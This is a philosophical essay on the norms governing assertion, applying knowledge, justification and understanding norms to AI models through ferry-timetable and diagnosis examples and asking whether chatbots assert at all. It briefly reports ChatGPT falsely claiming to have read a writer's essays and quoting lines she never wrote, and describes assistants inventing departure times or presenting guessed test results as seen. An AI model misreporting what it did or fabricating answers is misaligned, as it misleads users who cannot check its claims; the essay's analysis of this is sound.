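Much of the evidence for the knowledge norm shows that something is lacking when people assert what they do not know. In *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion*, Graham (2023) agrees but denies that the speaker has done anything impermissible. The best assertions express knowledge, but an assertion can be permissible without it, as most people seem to agree when researchers ask them about reasonable mistakes. Turri once defended a similar view, that asserting well requires knowledge while asserting permissibly requires justification, but later gave it up.

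Graham has in mind a social norm, a rule that people hold each other to. People usually assert things to pass on knowledge, so they present themselves as knowing what they assert. But presenting yourself in a certain way does not mean that a rule requires you to be that way. When you walk into a shop, you present yourself as interested in buying something, yet nobody minds if you only look around.

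Graham also describes a proposal by the philosopher Peter van Elswyk that would explain the oddness of the sentence about the rain without any norm. Van Elswyk suggests that a plain English statement contains a silent "I know", so "Whales are mammals" means something like "Whales are mammals, I know." Adding "but I don't know that they are" then contradicts the silent part. Graham does not insist that this is correct, but if it is even a serious possibility, the oddness of the sentence is weaker evidence that speakers must know what they assert.

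In the ferry example, the answer from the current timetable is permissible and as good as an assertion about a departure time needs to be. The answer from the changed timetable is permissible but not the best, because it is false. The wrong guess and the lucky guess are both impermissible, even though the lucky guess is true. The assistant that made the lucky guess is like Alan, who won the hand with a bad bet. The answer from the unexplained timetable is permissible, because the official timetable is good evidence of when the ferry leaves, even for someone who cannot explain the schedule.

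The justification norm still leaves some room for excuses, because speakers can misjudge how good their grounds are. McKinnon imagines Mary, who is new to a university department and says a meeting starts at 4:00 because the last one did. She doesn't know that the last meeting was an exception, and one meeting is too little to go on. An assistant that based its answer on one traveller's post from last summer might be in the same position.

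### How strong the grounds must be

"Good enough" is vague, and no single probability threshold seems to make it precise. The lottery ticket and basketball score examples suggest that the more probable of two claims can be the one you may not assert. Lackey and Douven can say that reasonableness is not the same as high probability, but then they need to explain what else it involves.

Gerken and Petersen, in *Epistemic norms of assertion and action*, distinguish norms with a fixed threshold from norms whose threshold varies. McKinnon's and Gerken's rules are of the second kind. McKinnon uses DeRose's example of a bank that someone has seen open on previous Saturdays. That evidence is enough to say the bank will be open next Saturday if little depends on it, but not if a mistake would be disastrous. Witnesses in serious court cases need especially strong evidence, and mathematicians at a conference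 could agree to assert only what they can prove.

The threshold may also be quite low. In *Assertion is Weak*, Mandelkern and Dorst argue that asserting something requires no more than ordinary belief, and that ordinary belief doesn't require very much. They think speakers trade accuracy against informativeness. "The last ferry leaves some time this evening" is very likely to be true but of little use to someone deciding whether to order dessert. "It leaves at 22:40" is more useful but more likely to be wrong.

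McKinnon says that the context that sets the threshold is fixed from the speaker's perspective, not from that of someone judging the assertion afterwards. Suppose the traveller has to reach a hospital on the mainland tonight but does not mention it. If the threshold depended on what was really at stake, the assistant could break the rule without being able to tell, which is the critics' objection to the knowledge norm. If it depends on what the assistant has reason to think is at stake, the traveller gets an answer suited to a casual question.

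A sliding threshold also makes flat statements harder to interpret. Willard-Kyle compares the norm of assertion to the rule that everyone drives on the same side of the road. If some people assert whatever is probable and others only what is certain, hearers cannot tell how much to rely on what anyone says. This is a serious difficulty for an assistant that answers millions of strangers, who may each read the same flat statement differently. Its developers could state a threshold openly, like the numerical ones in some tests of language models, but the justification norm does not determine which threshold they should choose.

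### The hearer who needs the truth

The betting analogy leaves out who bears the loss. Bonnie lost her own money on a good bet, but when the assistant gives a well-supported answer that is false, the traveller misses the ferry. This omission makes the justification norm look like a rule for the convenience of speakers. Willard-Kyle points out that hearers lose nothing if a speaker like Sebastian lacks belief, because the information is just as good. But hearers do lose something when the information is false.

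But a stricter rule would not have helped the traveller. The assistant had no sign that the timetable had changed, so it would have answered the same way whether the timetable was right or wrong. To do better, it would need to check for late changes or say where its answer came from, and the justification norm can require either when the stakes are high. Graham adds that the norm also promotes truth. Well-supported claims are usually true, so people who enforce the norm make each other's assertions more reliable.

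The assistant also remains responsible for its answer after giving it. If a notice about the 22:10 sailing appears while the traveller is still asking about restaurants, the assistant can no longer defend what it said and should correct itself.

Ferreira Filho argues that the norm of assertion should concern what the hearer gains rather than what the speaker knows. In Manuel García-Carpintero's version, one must assert something only if doing so puts the audience in a position to know it. This permits Stella's lesson and rules out the answer from the changed timetable. Willard-Kyle objects that it also rules out good assertions. In *Les Misérables*, for example, the reformed convict Jean Valjean could properly tell his pursuer, Inspector Javert, "You'll never believe that I've changed even though I have!" Javert could never know this, because he would have to believe that Valjean has changed,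 which would make the statement false.

McKinnon's version of the justification norm gives hearers the least protection against falsehood of the four, since it sometimes permits speakers to say what they know is false. If one of Jim's pupils learns of the newer model and accuses him of lying, Jim can reply that he was teaching the subject in stages and would have corrected the simple model later. An assistant that gives a traveller a convenient simplification usually has no later chance to correct it.

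## The view that some claims also require understanding

In the unexplained timetable case, the assistant gives the right departure time but has no idea how the service works. Its answer satisfies both the knowledge norm and the justification norm. Few travellers would object to the assistant's lack of understanding, but patients might if it were telling them about an illness.

Suppose a patient who has been tired for months has some blood tests and asks an AI assistant what they showed. The assistant can see one line of the hospital's records, where a blood specialist has entered "pernicious anaemia". It replies, "You have pernicious anaemia," which is true. The patient asks why. The assistant can describe how people get the disease in general, but it has not seen the test results and cannot say what in them led to this diagnosis. Some philosophers think that a doctor in the same position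 should not have announced the diagnosis, even though the doctor knew it was correct.

### What understanding adds to knowledge

A student could memorise how pernicious anaemia develops, know that the account is true and still understand very little of it. In people with the disease, the immune system attacks the stomach cells that make a protein the gut uses to absorb vitamin B12. Without enough B12, the body cannot produce enough healthy red blood cells. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives the similar example of a student who memorises many facts from a textbook.

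According to Alison Hills, to understand why something is so, you have to grasp how it is related to the reason for it. Such a student lacks this grasp, which Hills describes as having the relationship under your control. With it, you can explain the relationship and similar cases too. If you understand why the patient is anaemic, you can work out that someone whose stomach has been removed may become anaemic in the same way. You can also see that eating more meat would do little for the patient, who cannot absorb the B12 in it, but might help someone whose diet contained hardly any.

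Most epistemologists agree that abilities like these are part of understanding why, and many conclude that understanding is a kind of know-how. Emily Sullivan rejects that conclusion in *Understanding: not know-how*, arguing that these abilities are the same kind people use when they know ordinary facts and are unlike practical skills.

A nurse and a haematologist may both know that the patient has pernicious anaemia, but the haematologist probably understands the condition better. In *Towards a Knowledge-Based Account of Understanding*, Kelp proposes that perfect understanding of something is the fullest possible knowledge of it, and that people understand it better the closer they come to that. *Explicating objectual understanding* instead proposes three scales: how well a person can use a theory, how well the theory fits the facts, and how justified the person is in accepting it. On this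 proposal, if two doctors accept the same theory for the same reasons, the one who is better at applying it could understand the disease better.

Kelp treats understanding as a kind of knowledge, as does Grimm (2006) in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge*. If they are right, a speaker under a rule that requires understanding must know more things, or know them in a more connected way, but doesn't need anything wholly different from knowledge.

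### Whether all of it must be true

Nobody can know a falsehood, but philosophers dispute whether people can understand something through one. In *Understanding and The Facts*, Elgin (2007) argues that they can, because science relies on models that are strictly false. The ideal gas law, for example, treats gas molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract each other. No real gas is like that, yet learning the law helps people understand why a sealed can may burst in a fire. Elgin still expects an account to be sensitive to the facts, but it need not match them in every detail.

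Jonathan Kvanvig holds that understanding requires truth, at least in the beliefs that are central to a subject. People sometimes say "I understand that the train leaves at seven" when it leaves at eight, but Kvanvig takes them to be hedging, meaning roughly "I believe so, but I'm not sure." A defender of his view could add that physicists who use the gas law believe only that many gases behave much as if their molecules were points, which is true. *The Truth About Better Understanding?* (Ross 2021) also defends a strict truth requirement against Elgin. J. Adam Carter and Emma Gordon object that if some understanding needed no true beliefs at all, it would be hard to explain why people who disagree about such understanding think the facts are relevant.

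The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Elgin (2021) counts anything only approximately true as strictly false. Someone who is content with approximate truth will find far fewer falsehoods in science. But the dispute does affect what a doctor may say. "Your body is attacking its own vitamin supply" is a false description of pernicious anaemia that could still help a patient see why a better diet is not enough. On Elgin's view, such a simplification might be part of understanding the disease, while on Kvanvig's, the doctor understands it only by also having a more accurate account in mind.

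### The doctor who repeats a colleague's verdict

The argument that some assertions require more than knowledge begins with a case from Jennifer Lackey. Matilda, an experienced oncologist, orders scans for Derek, who has had severe abdominal pain. The results arrive on her day off, so Nancy, a competent medical student, reviews them. Just before Derek's appointment, Nancy has time to tell Matilda only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. Matilda then says to Derek, "I am very sorry to tell you this, but you have pancreatic cancer."

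The diagnosis is correct and Nancy is reliable, so Lackey thinks Matilda knows it. But Matilda has only Nancy's word for it and knows almost nothing else about the results. Lackey calls this isolated second-hand knowledge. Lackey holds that Matilda should not have stated the diagnosis flatly, because a patient can expect an oncologist to be able to explain or justify it, at least in part. Likewise, a professor should not write in a reference that a student has "very polished writing skills" if she has never read his work and is only repeating what a colleague told her.

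Carter and Gordon (2011), in *Norms of assertion: the quantity and quality of epistemic support*, use these cases to criticise the whole debate. The usual rules differ in how much support they require. A rule that requires only truth requires no support, the justification norm requires some, and the knowledge norm requires enough to make a true belief knowledge. If only the amount mattered, anyone who knows something would have enough support to assert it. But Matilda knows the diagnosis and still seems to lack something, so the kind of support must matter too.

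Carter and Gordon conclude that Matilda lacks understanding, and they consider what she might fail to understand. She needs to understand why Derek's condition was diagnosed as it was. She should be able to say what the scans showed and why they ruled out other explanations. She does not need to understand cancer in general. Derek would not mind hearing his result from someone trained only to read tests for pancreatic cancer, but he would mind if a world authority on cancer announced it without having looked at his tests. She also does not need to understand why he developed the disease. A friend of his sister might know all about his family history and past infections and still be unable to diagnose him.

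How much a speaker must understand depends on the speaker's role. A maths teacher who marks an answer wrong should have more to say than "the answer key says so", but need not be able to defend the axioms of arithmetic. Someone who says "The bird is yellow" need not explain anything. Carter and Gordon therefore claim only that some assertions require understanding, and do not try to define exactly which ones. This conflicts with Williamson's assumption that a single rule governs all assertions. But Williamson's main reason for the assumption was that a simple theory would be more satisfying. DeRose, who also defends the knowledge norm, called the assumption "little more than an item of faith", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports.

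Peter Milne objects that Matilda failed to do her job properly but that her evidence still entitled her to say what she said. Lackey replies that the medical profession has such standards because assertions like Matilda's are defective. If oncologists could just pass on a single colleague's word, patients would have no reason to consult them. This explains well why the profession has the rule, but it does not show that it is a rule of assertion itself. Scientists are expected to keep their data so that others can check their results, but losing the data does not make it improper to assert the published results.

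### A colleague in the room

Some critics deny that Matilda knows the diagnosis. Mona Simion thinks Matilda simply has too little evidence, in which case the knowledge norm already explains what is wrong with her statement. Benton, in *Expert Opinion and Second-Hand Knowledge*, avoids this complication by making Nancy a fully qualified oncologist. He then has Nancy sit beside Matilda during the appointment. Matilda knows no more about the scans than before, but Benton now finds nothing wrong with her statement, because Nancy can answer Derek's questions. If the problem were Matilda's own grasp of the diagnosis, Nancy's presence should not fix it.

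This suggests a weaker rule, that an expert should assert something only if she knows it and has good reason to think someone present can explain it. Benton thinks even this rule is too strict. Matilda could come alone, give Derek the diagnosis, say she has not yet reviewed the results properly, and offer him another appointment soon to go through them. Lackey thinks Derek would still be right to resent hearing the diagnosis this way. Benton replies that any remaining fault would be moral or professional, since doctors should give bad news when they can also help the patient make sense of it.

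Benton also notices a tension with Lackey's case of Sebastian, the paediatrician who tells parents that vaccines do not cause autism although he no longer believes it. Lackey approves of Sebastian's assertion even though he does not know it to be true, but disapproves of Matilda's even though she knows hers is. For experts, it seems, having examined the evidence matters more than knowing the conclusion. This makes some sense, because Sebastian can take the parents through the evidence and Matilda cannot do the same for Derek. But it makes Lackey's requirement look like a rule about what experts should be able to provide to the people who consult them. Carter, in *Assertion, Uniqueness and Epistemic Hypocrisy*, later argued against a single norm without relying on cases like Matilda's.

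### How science depends on second-hand knowledge

In *Expert Assertion and Knowledge*, Bird and Hills (2024) do not think Matilda did anything wrong. They wonder whether they think so because they live with a national health service, in which patients mainly want the system to get the diagnosis right. Someone who pays a specialist might feel cheated to get a junior colleague's opinion, as might a couple who hired a celebrity chef for their wedding and got the sous-chef instead.

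Bird and Hills argue mainly that science could not work if experts never asserted things on other people's word. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Chris Whitty, England's Chief Medical Officer, told the public about infections, new variants and vaccines. He spoke as an expert, but other people had done most of the analysis. Bird and Hills also imagine Fabiola, a physicist who needs an experiment to establish one claim and a long proof to connect it to another. She gives each task to a separate team and announces both results when the teams report success. She could check their work herself, but that would take weeks and would probably be less reliable than the checks they have already made. Lackey's rule would forbid Fabiola to assert either result, and much published research would break it too.

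They also describe a conversation in which Matilda tries to obey Lackey's rule. She may tell Derek that Nancy knows he has cancer, because she learned this from Nancy's report and the hospital's statistics on Nancy's accuracy, neither of which requires expertise in oncology. She may also agree that if Nancy knows it, it is true. But when Derek asks whether he has cancer, she has to reply that she is not in a position to tell him.

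This counts strongly against a rule that forbids all experts to assert isolated second-hand knowledge, but it is less clear that it refutes Carter and Gordon. In another of Bird and Hills's cases, a haematologist called Sarah receives a laboratory's result without the underlying data and tells her patient, "you are anaemic—you have a low red blood cell count." Sarah has not analysed the blood, but she can say why the patient counts as anaemic. Nancy's one-line verdict gave Matilda no such explanation to offer Derek. Fabiola is a stronger counterexample, since she announces the experimental result without having seen any of the evidence for it.

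Bird and Hills attribute some of the remaining unease to what speakers have led others to expect. In another of Lackey's cases, a NASA manager, Smith, testifies at a hearing on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. He correctly says that a failed O-ring seal caused it, but he has neglected his duties and is only repeating a co-worker. Bird and Hills compare him with Jones, an engineer who mentions the same failed seal as an example while advising a committee on nuclear reactors, and who is also relying on what colleagues said. Only Smith seems to have let anyone down, because his committee had invited him to use his expertise to say what caused the loss.

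The authors limit their conclusion to science and medicine. They allow that in ethics or art criticism, people may need to reach their own judgement, and a speaker may need to understand why an action is wrong before calling it wrong. Dividing up the work may be less appropriate there than in a laboratory.

### Explaining as a separate act

Turri keeps the knowledge norm (people should assert only what they know) and argues from it that people should explain only what they understand. On his account, an explanation consists of assertions that answer questions such as "how?" and "why?", and to understand something is to know the answers to such questions.

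As with knowledge, ordinary conversation provides some evidence. "Do you understand why the fire started?" can be a request for an explanation, and "Sorry, I don't understand it myself" is a good reason not to give one. Someone who offered to explain the fire while admitting they did not understand it would sound absurd. On this view, Matilda may tell Derek that he has cancer but may not explain what the scans showed. That accounts for much of what bothers people about the case, since patients expect an oncologist who gives a diagnosis to explain it.

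The third premise is open to question. The student who memorised the textbook knows the answer to "Why do people with pernicious anaemia lack B12?" Turri says that understanding increases with the number of relevant questions you can answer and the detail of your answers, so the student has a little understanding and may give that explanation. Hills would ask whether the student could also work out what happens after stomach surgery.

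### Three claims about a diagnosis

The assistant that read the haematologist's entry is in much the same position as Matilda. It might claim that the patient has pernicious anaemia, explain why the patient has it, or present the diagnosis as its own expert judgement. These authors wrote about human speakers, but their views can be extended to an assistant, supposing it can assert and know things:

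| View | "You have pernicious anaemia" | "You have it because you can't absorb B12" | "In my expert judgement, you have pernicious anaemia" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lackey | Reasonable grounds, if the patient can't expect more | Reasonable grounds, if the patient can't expect more | More than a colleague's word, and some ability to justify the diagnosis |
| Carter and Gordon | Grounds or knowledge, if its role demands no more | Grounds or knowledge, if its role demands no more | Understanding of why the results led to this diagnosis |
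| Turri | Knowledge | Understanding, meaning knowledge of the answer to "why?" | Knowledge of the diagnosis and of having judged the case |
| Bird and Hills | Knowledge, even if second-hand | Knowledge, even if second-hand | Knowledge, plus whatever work it has led the patient to expect |

The assistant can properly make the first claim on all four views, as long as the patient does not take it for a specialist who has studied the results. It can also give the general explanation, which comes from reliable textbooks.

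But "Why?" may also mean "Why does anyone think I have this?" A language model could easily reply that the patient's B12 was low and the red blood cells were unusually large. Both are common in pernicious anaemia, so this would probably be true. But the model would have inferred the test results from the diagnosis and then given them as the reasons for it. The patient would think the model had seen test results that it had only guessed.

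The third claim is improper on every view, because the assistant did not judge the case. The assistant can properly say "A haematologist made this diagnosis", because it read that in the records and knows it. If the hospital gave the assistant the full results and it worked out the diagnosis itself, these views would disagree about whether being right on good evidence was enough. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, argues that language models can be credible experts in some conditions but cannot understand anything, on Hills's criteria or on either of two other accounts. If DuVall is right, Carter and Gordon's rule would never let a model present a diagnosis as its own expert judgement, however accurate the diagnosis was.

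DuVall's second conclusion is hard to accept in that general form. Hills describes understanding largely by what it lets people do, and current models can often explain a disease in new words and work out what would happen if the case changed. People disagree about whether a program that does this also grasps anything, but developers can test for these abilities one subject at a time.

An assistant with only the one-line entry could say, "Your haematologist has recorded pernicious anaemia. I can't see your test results, but your haematologist can explain what in them pointed to it." This would direct the patient to someone who understands the diagnosis, and the assistant would not be claiming that understanding for itself.

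## The view that AI systems do not make assertions

Some philosophers think AI systems can't make assertions. If they are right, it doesn't matter for these systems which norm governs assertion, because a system that can't assert can neither follow nor break such a norm. In the same way, a cat that moves a chess piece doesn't break the rules of chess, because it isn't playing. The knowledge norm and the justification norm both count the assistant's wrong guess about the ferry as improper. But if the assistant asserted nothing, neither norm applies, and a traveller who misses the ferry needs some other ground for complaint.

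Stone and Stojnić (2026) argue in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that a chatbot's sentences have their ordinary meanings even if the chatbot itself means nothing by them. They give the example of the writer Amanda Guinzburg, who in 2025 asked ChatGPT to help choose essays to send to a literary agent. When she asked whether it was really reading them, it replied, "I am actually reading them—every word," and quoted lines she had never written. It had not retrieved the essays, so the reply was false in the ordinary meaning of its words, whether or not ChatGPT asserted it.

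### Having something to lose

In *AI assertion*, Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn set two requirements for making assertions. The speaker's outputs must have a descriptive function, which is roughly to tell people how things are. Assertion is also a social practice with norms, so other people must be able to sanction the speaker for violating them. A language model that has only learned to predict text fails the first requirement, since its outputs only have to be likely continuations. Models that developers have fine-tuned for correctness or groundedness may meet the first requirement, but they fail the second.

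Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, explain that sanctioning a speaker, in this sense, requires that people keep track of how credible the speaker is, that the speaker be sensitive to this, and that losing credibility be bad for the speaker. People can keep track of how often a chatbot is right, and training on human ratings may make it sensitive to their judgements. The third condition is the obstacle. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings, which cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. It meets the first two conditions, but it seems implausible that it asserts anything, because it has no interests that a bad reputation could harm. They suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something to have interests.

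Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, quotes the judgment that "nothing can be good or bad for them" about two early systems, Google's LaMDA and DeepMind's Sparrow. Current models are far more capable, but this alone does not undermine the argument, because a system could become more accurate without coming to care whether anyone trusts it.

The third condition may be too strict. A dying man who tells a nurse where he hid his will has very little credibility left to lose, but he is clearly asserting something. One could reply that he has spent his life in a practice where his credibility mattered to him. But then whether he makes an assertion depends on the kind of speaker he is rather than on whether anyone can still sanction him.

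If Butlin and Viebahn are right, the traveller can stop trusting the assistant and report the mistake, but this no more sanctions the assistant than pressing the button on the thermometer sanctions the thermometer. Only a person or an organisation could then be answerable for the wrong departure time.

### What speakers owe each other

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, also denies that current models can assert, but for a different reason. People who cooperate in a conversation have what Almotahari calls discursive respect. They take proper account of what the other person wants from the conversation, and act accordingly. Suppose you ask a lost stranger at a station, "Do you need help finding something?" The stranger says yes and begins to explain, but you reply that you were just curious and walk off. You have failed to show discursive respect. The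 argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. To assert something, you must be able to pass on knowledge as people do when an assertion goes well, by giving your word to someone you are cooperating with.
2. Cooperating in a conversation requires discursive respect.
3. If someone you are cooperating with has discursive respect for you, you owe it to them in return. Otherwise you are mooching.
4. Nobody owes discursive respect to a current language model.
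5. So current models do not have it for us, and therefore cannot assert anything.

The fourth step compares walking away while a friend is mid-sentence with closing the tab while a chatbot is still answering. You owe your friend an explanation or an apology, but you owe the chatbot nothing. Some people do feel they should be polite to chatbots. Almotahari compares them to video game players who dislike hurting a dog they know isn't real.

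The third step is easier to question. Perhaps a system could be disposed to take account of your aims even if nobody could treat it unfairly. You would then owe it nothing, but that would not show that it lacked the disposition. Almotahari holds that a disposition that gave its owner no claim to fair treatment would not be the one that explains how people cooperate. This rescues the argument but makes the conclusion depend heavily on a narrow definition of assertion. Almotahari accepts that very young children do not assert in this sense either, although people ordinarily say they do.

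Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller defend machine assertion with the example of an airport loudspeaker. If an announcement is an assertion when an employee makes it, they ask, why isn't it one when a computer makes the same announcement and passengers learn the same thing? Almotahari replies that the passengers learn it in different ways. They can take the employee's word for it, but they may be relying on the computer as they would on an accurate clock. If so, the assistant that gave the wrong departure time is like a wrong clock. It did not break its word, because it never gave anyone its word. Whoever provided the assistant may still have to explain the error.

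### Speaking for a company or a user

A person can also speak for someone else. The philosopher Philip Nickel imagines a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy a bag of flour and is responsible for what she says. Nickel thinks that responsibility for a machine's speech likewise lies with people or companies, or with nobody. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel give the example of a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and takes responsibility for every fine the system issues.

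This works well if the ferry company runs the assistant on its own website. The company has put it there to tell customers when ferries leave, so "The last ferry leaves at 22:40" is the company's assertion. The assertion is improper because the company could easily have given the assistant its timetable.

It works less well for a general-purpose assistant whose maker has never heard of the ferry. Williams and Bayne object that in such cases it is unclear which person or company the assistant speaks for. They add a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. Someone who reads out another person's script only relays it and asserts nothing, but someone with more freedom, such as a spokesperson, makes assertions about what the other person thinks, and so needs the abilities of an ordinary speaker. A chatbot does more than read out a script, but treating it as a spokesperson assumes that it can already assert.

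Users can themselves assert what a chatbot has written. If the traveller copies the departure time into a message to a friend, the traveller has asserted it and is answerable to the friend. The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues that people who assert something publicly should stake some of their reputation on it. The traveller can do that, but it benefits only the friend, because the traveller had only the chatbot to rely on.

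Löhr thinks proxies leave a gap in responsibility. Löhr imagines "Alexa 2.0", a home assistant that keeps learning from its owner after it is sold. If you use it to order chocolate and get socks, Amazon owes you an apology. But if it tells you that the sun is shining when it isn't, Löhr thinks Amazon is not responsible, because Amazon could not predict or control that particular statement from a device that was still learning. Yet an assertion normally creates an obligation to the person who hears it, so someone should owe you something. Löhr concludes that we must either extend the notion of responsibility to chatbots or admit that we have no words for what they do, and prefers the first option.

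This lets companies off too easily. A ferry company can't predict which mistakes a new clerk will make, but it is still answerable for them because it gave the clerk the job. Likewise, a developer can know that its assistant invents departure times without knowing which ones it will invent. Löhr allows that Amazon would become liable if the mistakes went on for months, but a developer that knew about the problem before the sale can be liable before anyone complains.

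Löhr is right that something personal is missing. A company can refund the traveller's hotel bill, but there may be no person who gave the wrong time and can be sorry for it. The same is true when a timetable has a misprint, and people deal with misprints without a new notion of responsibility.

### Playing along

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) argues that talking to a chatbot is a kind of make-believe. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. His secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. Weizenbaum worried that the program caused delusions in normal people. Mallory thinks the secretary was more like a theatregoer who cries when a character dies. If she had believed the program was a person, she might have worried about switching it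 off.

People can learn facts through make-believe. If someone tells you that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, you imagine Italy as a boot and learn where the town is. You can also learn the answer to a sum by pretending to ask a calculator a question. On Mallory's view, the chatbot is a fictional character, and whether you should trust what it says depends on the real system that generates it.

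On this view, when the assistant gives the wrong departure time, a character in a game has told the traveller something false, but nobody has told the traveller anything outside the game. The traveller still misses the ferry, and the fault must lie in how someone built the system or in how the traveller relied on it.

Mallory's account fits ELIZA better than it fits the traveller, who is checking a fact on the way to the harbour and doesn't seem to be imagining anything. Mallory accepts that some users are mistaken about what they are talking to, but the traveller need not be mistaken either. People can rely on an answer without a view on whether someone asserted it. Williams and Bayne also object that, on this account, a chatbot is only a more convincing prop than a calculator. They think chatbots are closer to human speakers in substance, not just in appearance.

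### Halfway to assertion

Williams and Bayne themselves propose that chatbots are "proto-asserters", and compare them to toddlers. A toddler who is asked what she did today might say "zoo!", but it is unclear whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo. She may only partly understand the word, and she does not worry about her reputation, but she can learn from corrections such as "that's not a dinosaur, that's a rhinoceros." Williams and Bayne think the ability to assert develops gradually, just as a child who takes a few unsteady steps is neither a full walker nor a non-walker.

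Chatbots can defend a claim, explain it, and withdraw it when someone shows that it is wrong. They also switch between stating facts and telling stories better than toddlers do. But it is doubtful whether they have full beliefs or intentions, and whether anything is bad for them. The self-cleaning thermometer is not even a proto-asserter, because it lacks most of these features. Green and Michel disagree with the whole approach because they think one cannot partly assert something, just as one cannot partly promise or bet.

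The comparison with toddlers reasonably explains why people's intuitions about chatbots conflict, but it helps little with the case of the wrong departure time. Adults correct toddlers without holding them to what they say, and wouldn't rely on one to tell them when the last ferry leaves. Companies, however, offer assistants to the public to answer exactly this kind of question. A company is no less responsible for a wrong answer because its assistant is only halfway to assertion, though that might lessen the assistant's own responsibility, if it has any.

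### The case that chatbots do assert

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, suspect that theories of assertion are too closely modelled on human beings. They predict that philosophers who set aside the merely human features will find a notion of assertion that fits machines. They suggest looking for one that maximises what the audience can know, and note that this would make the knowledge norm tempting. They do not develop the notion, partly because Cappelen has doubts about the whole category of assertion. Williams and Bayne reply that a revised notion would have to be a better theory of assertion, not just one that applies to machines.

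Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, go much further and argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from ordinary observations, for example that ChatGPT understood a question and answered it. They then argue that a system can't do such things without a whole network of other states, including beliefs and goals.

False answers are an obvious challenge to the claim that AI systems make assertions. When asked for the world record for crossing the English Channel on foot, ChatGPT 3.5 credited Dave Yeates with a walk of about 5 hours and 2 minutes in 1975. When then asked whether anyone could walk across the Channel, it said no. Douglas Hofstadter, who devised a similar question, thought that such replies showed there were no concepts behind the words. Cappelen and Dever call it a fallacy to infer from poor performance that a system has no mind. A wrong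 answer is still an answer, as when children make things up or adults remember events that never happened.

They are right that false or baseless statements can be assertions, since otherwise a norm of assertion would have nothing to forbid. But their opponents need not rely on ChatGPT's errors. Butlin and Viebahn's thermometer would assert nothing even if every reading were perfect. People also say that a calculator "answered" a question, so the everyday description does not settle whether ChatGPT asserted anything. Cappelen and Dever reject the claim that nothing is better or worse for ChatGPT, and the dispute depends more on that claim than on how often ChatGPT is wrong.

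On their view, the assistant may well have asserted the wrong departure time, and done so improperly, but this would not excuse the company that supplied the assistant. When a clerk gives a customer the wrong time, the clerk makes the assertion, but the customer can also complain to the employer.

### A standard for answers that nobody asserts

The traveller needs the right departure time whether or not anyone asserts it. Even if the assistant cannot assert anything, its makers still have to decide when it should state a time flatly and when it should say that it does not know. They could instead rely on a general warning that the assistant may be wrong. Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, in *AI talking science*, tested a similar warning in an experiment with 508 people, using a chatbot that gave information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. A disclaimer about its uncertain training data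 had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. A warning about a particular answer might work better, but the system would need some way to tell its well-supported answers from the rest.

One option is to judge assistants as people judge instruments. Ernest Sosa, whom Mallory quotes, counts an instrument as reliable if it would tend to answer questions correctly. A stopped clock is therefore faulty even when it happens to show the right time. A timetable that was accurate when printed was not a bad one just because the company later rescheduled a sailing. These judgements match the justification norm's treatment of the lucky guess and the changed timetable, although people would not describe a clock as unjustified.

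Overall reliability is not enough for an assistant. A kitchen thermometer answers one kind of question with much the same accuracy each time, but an assistant answers questions about almost anything. Suppose an assistant answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly by using good sources, and invents departure times for the other 50, of which 5 happen to be right. It is right 95.5 per cent of the time, but a traveller who asks about a ferry has only a 10 per cent chance of getting the right answer. The standard therefore has to apply to each answer, as a norm of assertion does. Good instruments already do this in a small way, as when a calculator responds to division by zero with an error message instead of a number.

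Reference books are a closer comparison in some respects, because they cover many subjects, name their sources and publish corrections. But people write and check the entries, so a reader can take somebody's word for the contents. Usually nobody checks an assistant's answer before the traveller reads it. The makers have to build checks into the system, or have it give the source of an answer so that the traveller can check it.

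The resulting standard, much like the justification norm, would require good enough grounds for each flat answer. Freiman and Miller similarly propose that what they call quasi-testimony must meet a norm resembling the one for human testimony. But the duty to meet the standard would fall on the people who make and supply the system, as it does with an instrument. We would need to ask only whether they had taken enough care, not whether the assistant was sincere or had an excuse.

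Assistants also make claims about themselves, which few instruments do. A printer should report low ink only if its sensor detects it, and an assistant should likewise say "I checked the timetable" only if it did. A traveller can look up a ferry time elsewhere but usually has no other way to find out what the assistant did, so makers have reason to be stricter about an assistant's claims about itself than about ferry times.

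## Which standard people, developers and language models apply

Companies that build AI assistants have to decide when an assistant may answer without hedging, and users will probably judge its answers by the standard they apply to each other. In the case of the changed timetable, the assistant had good evidence for a departure time that turned out to be wrong, so stating that time would meet the justification norm but break the knowledge norm. Since 2013, experimenters have described similar cases to thousands of people and asked what the speaker should say. The early results supported a rule that requires truth, as the knowledge norm does, but most of the later ones support the justification norm.

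### Maria's watch

Many of the experiments use a story from Turri's *The test of truth*. Maria owns so many watches that she keeps an inventory, which she knows is extremely accurate but not perfect. A dinner guest asks whether she has a 1990 Rolex Submariner, and the inventory lists one. Half the participants read that the inventory is right, and the other half read that this is one of the rare cases where it is wrong. All of them then say whether Maria should tell her guest that she has the watch.

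Maria's evidence is equally good in both versions, so people who apply the justification norm should give the same answer to each. But only 3% of those who read the true version said that Maria should not claim to have the watch, compared with over 80% of those who read the false version. That experiment had 61 participants, and Turri (2021), in *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification*, repeated it with 210. This time 92.7% said Maria should make the claim when it was true, and 18.8% said she should when it was false.

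Turri also varied who was asking. Between 65% and 74% of participants said Maria should not make the false claim, whether the person asking was a curious neighbour, an insurance appraiser or a federal prosecutor, with no clear trend. This is some evidence against McKinnon's and Gerken's view that speakers need better grounds when more is at stake. But an extremely accurate inventory may be good enough even for a prosecutor.

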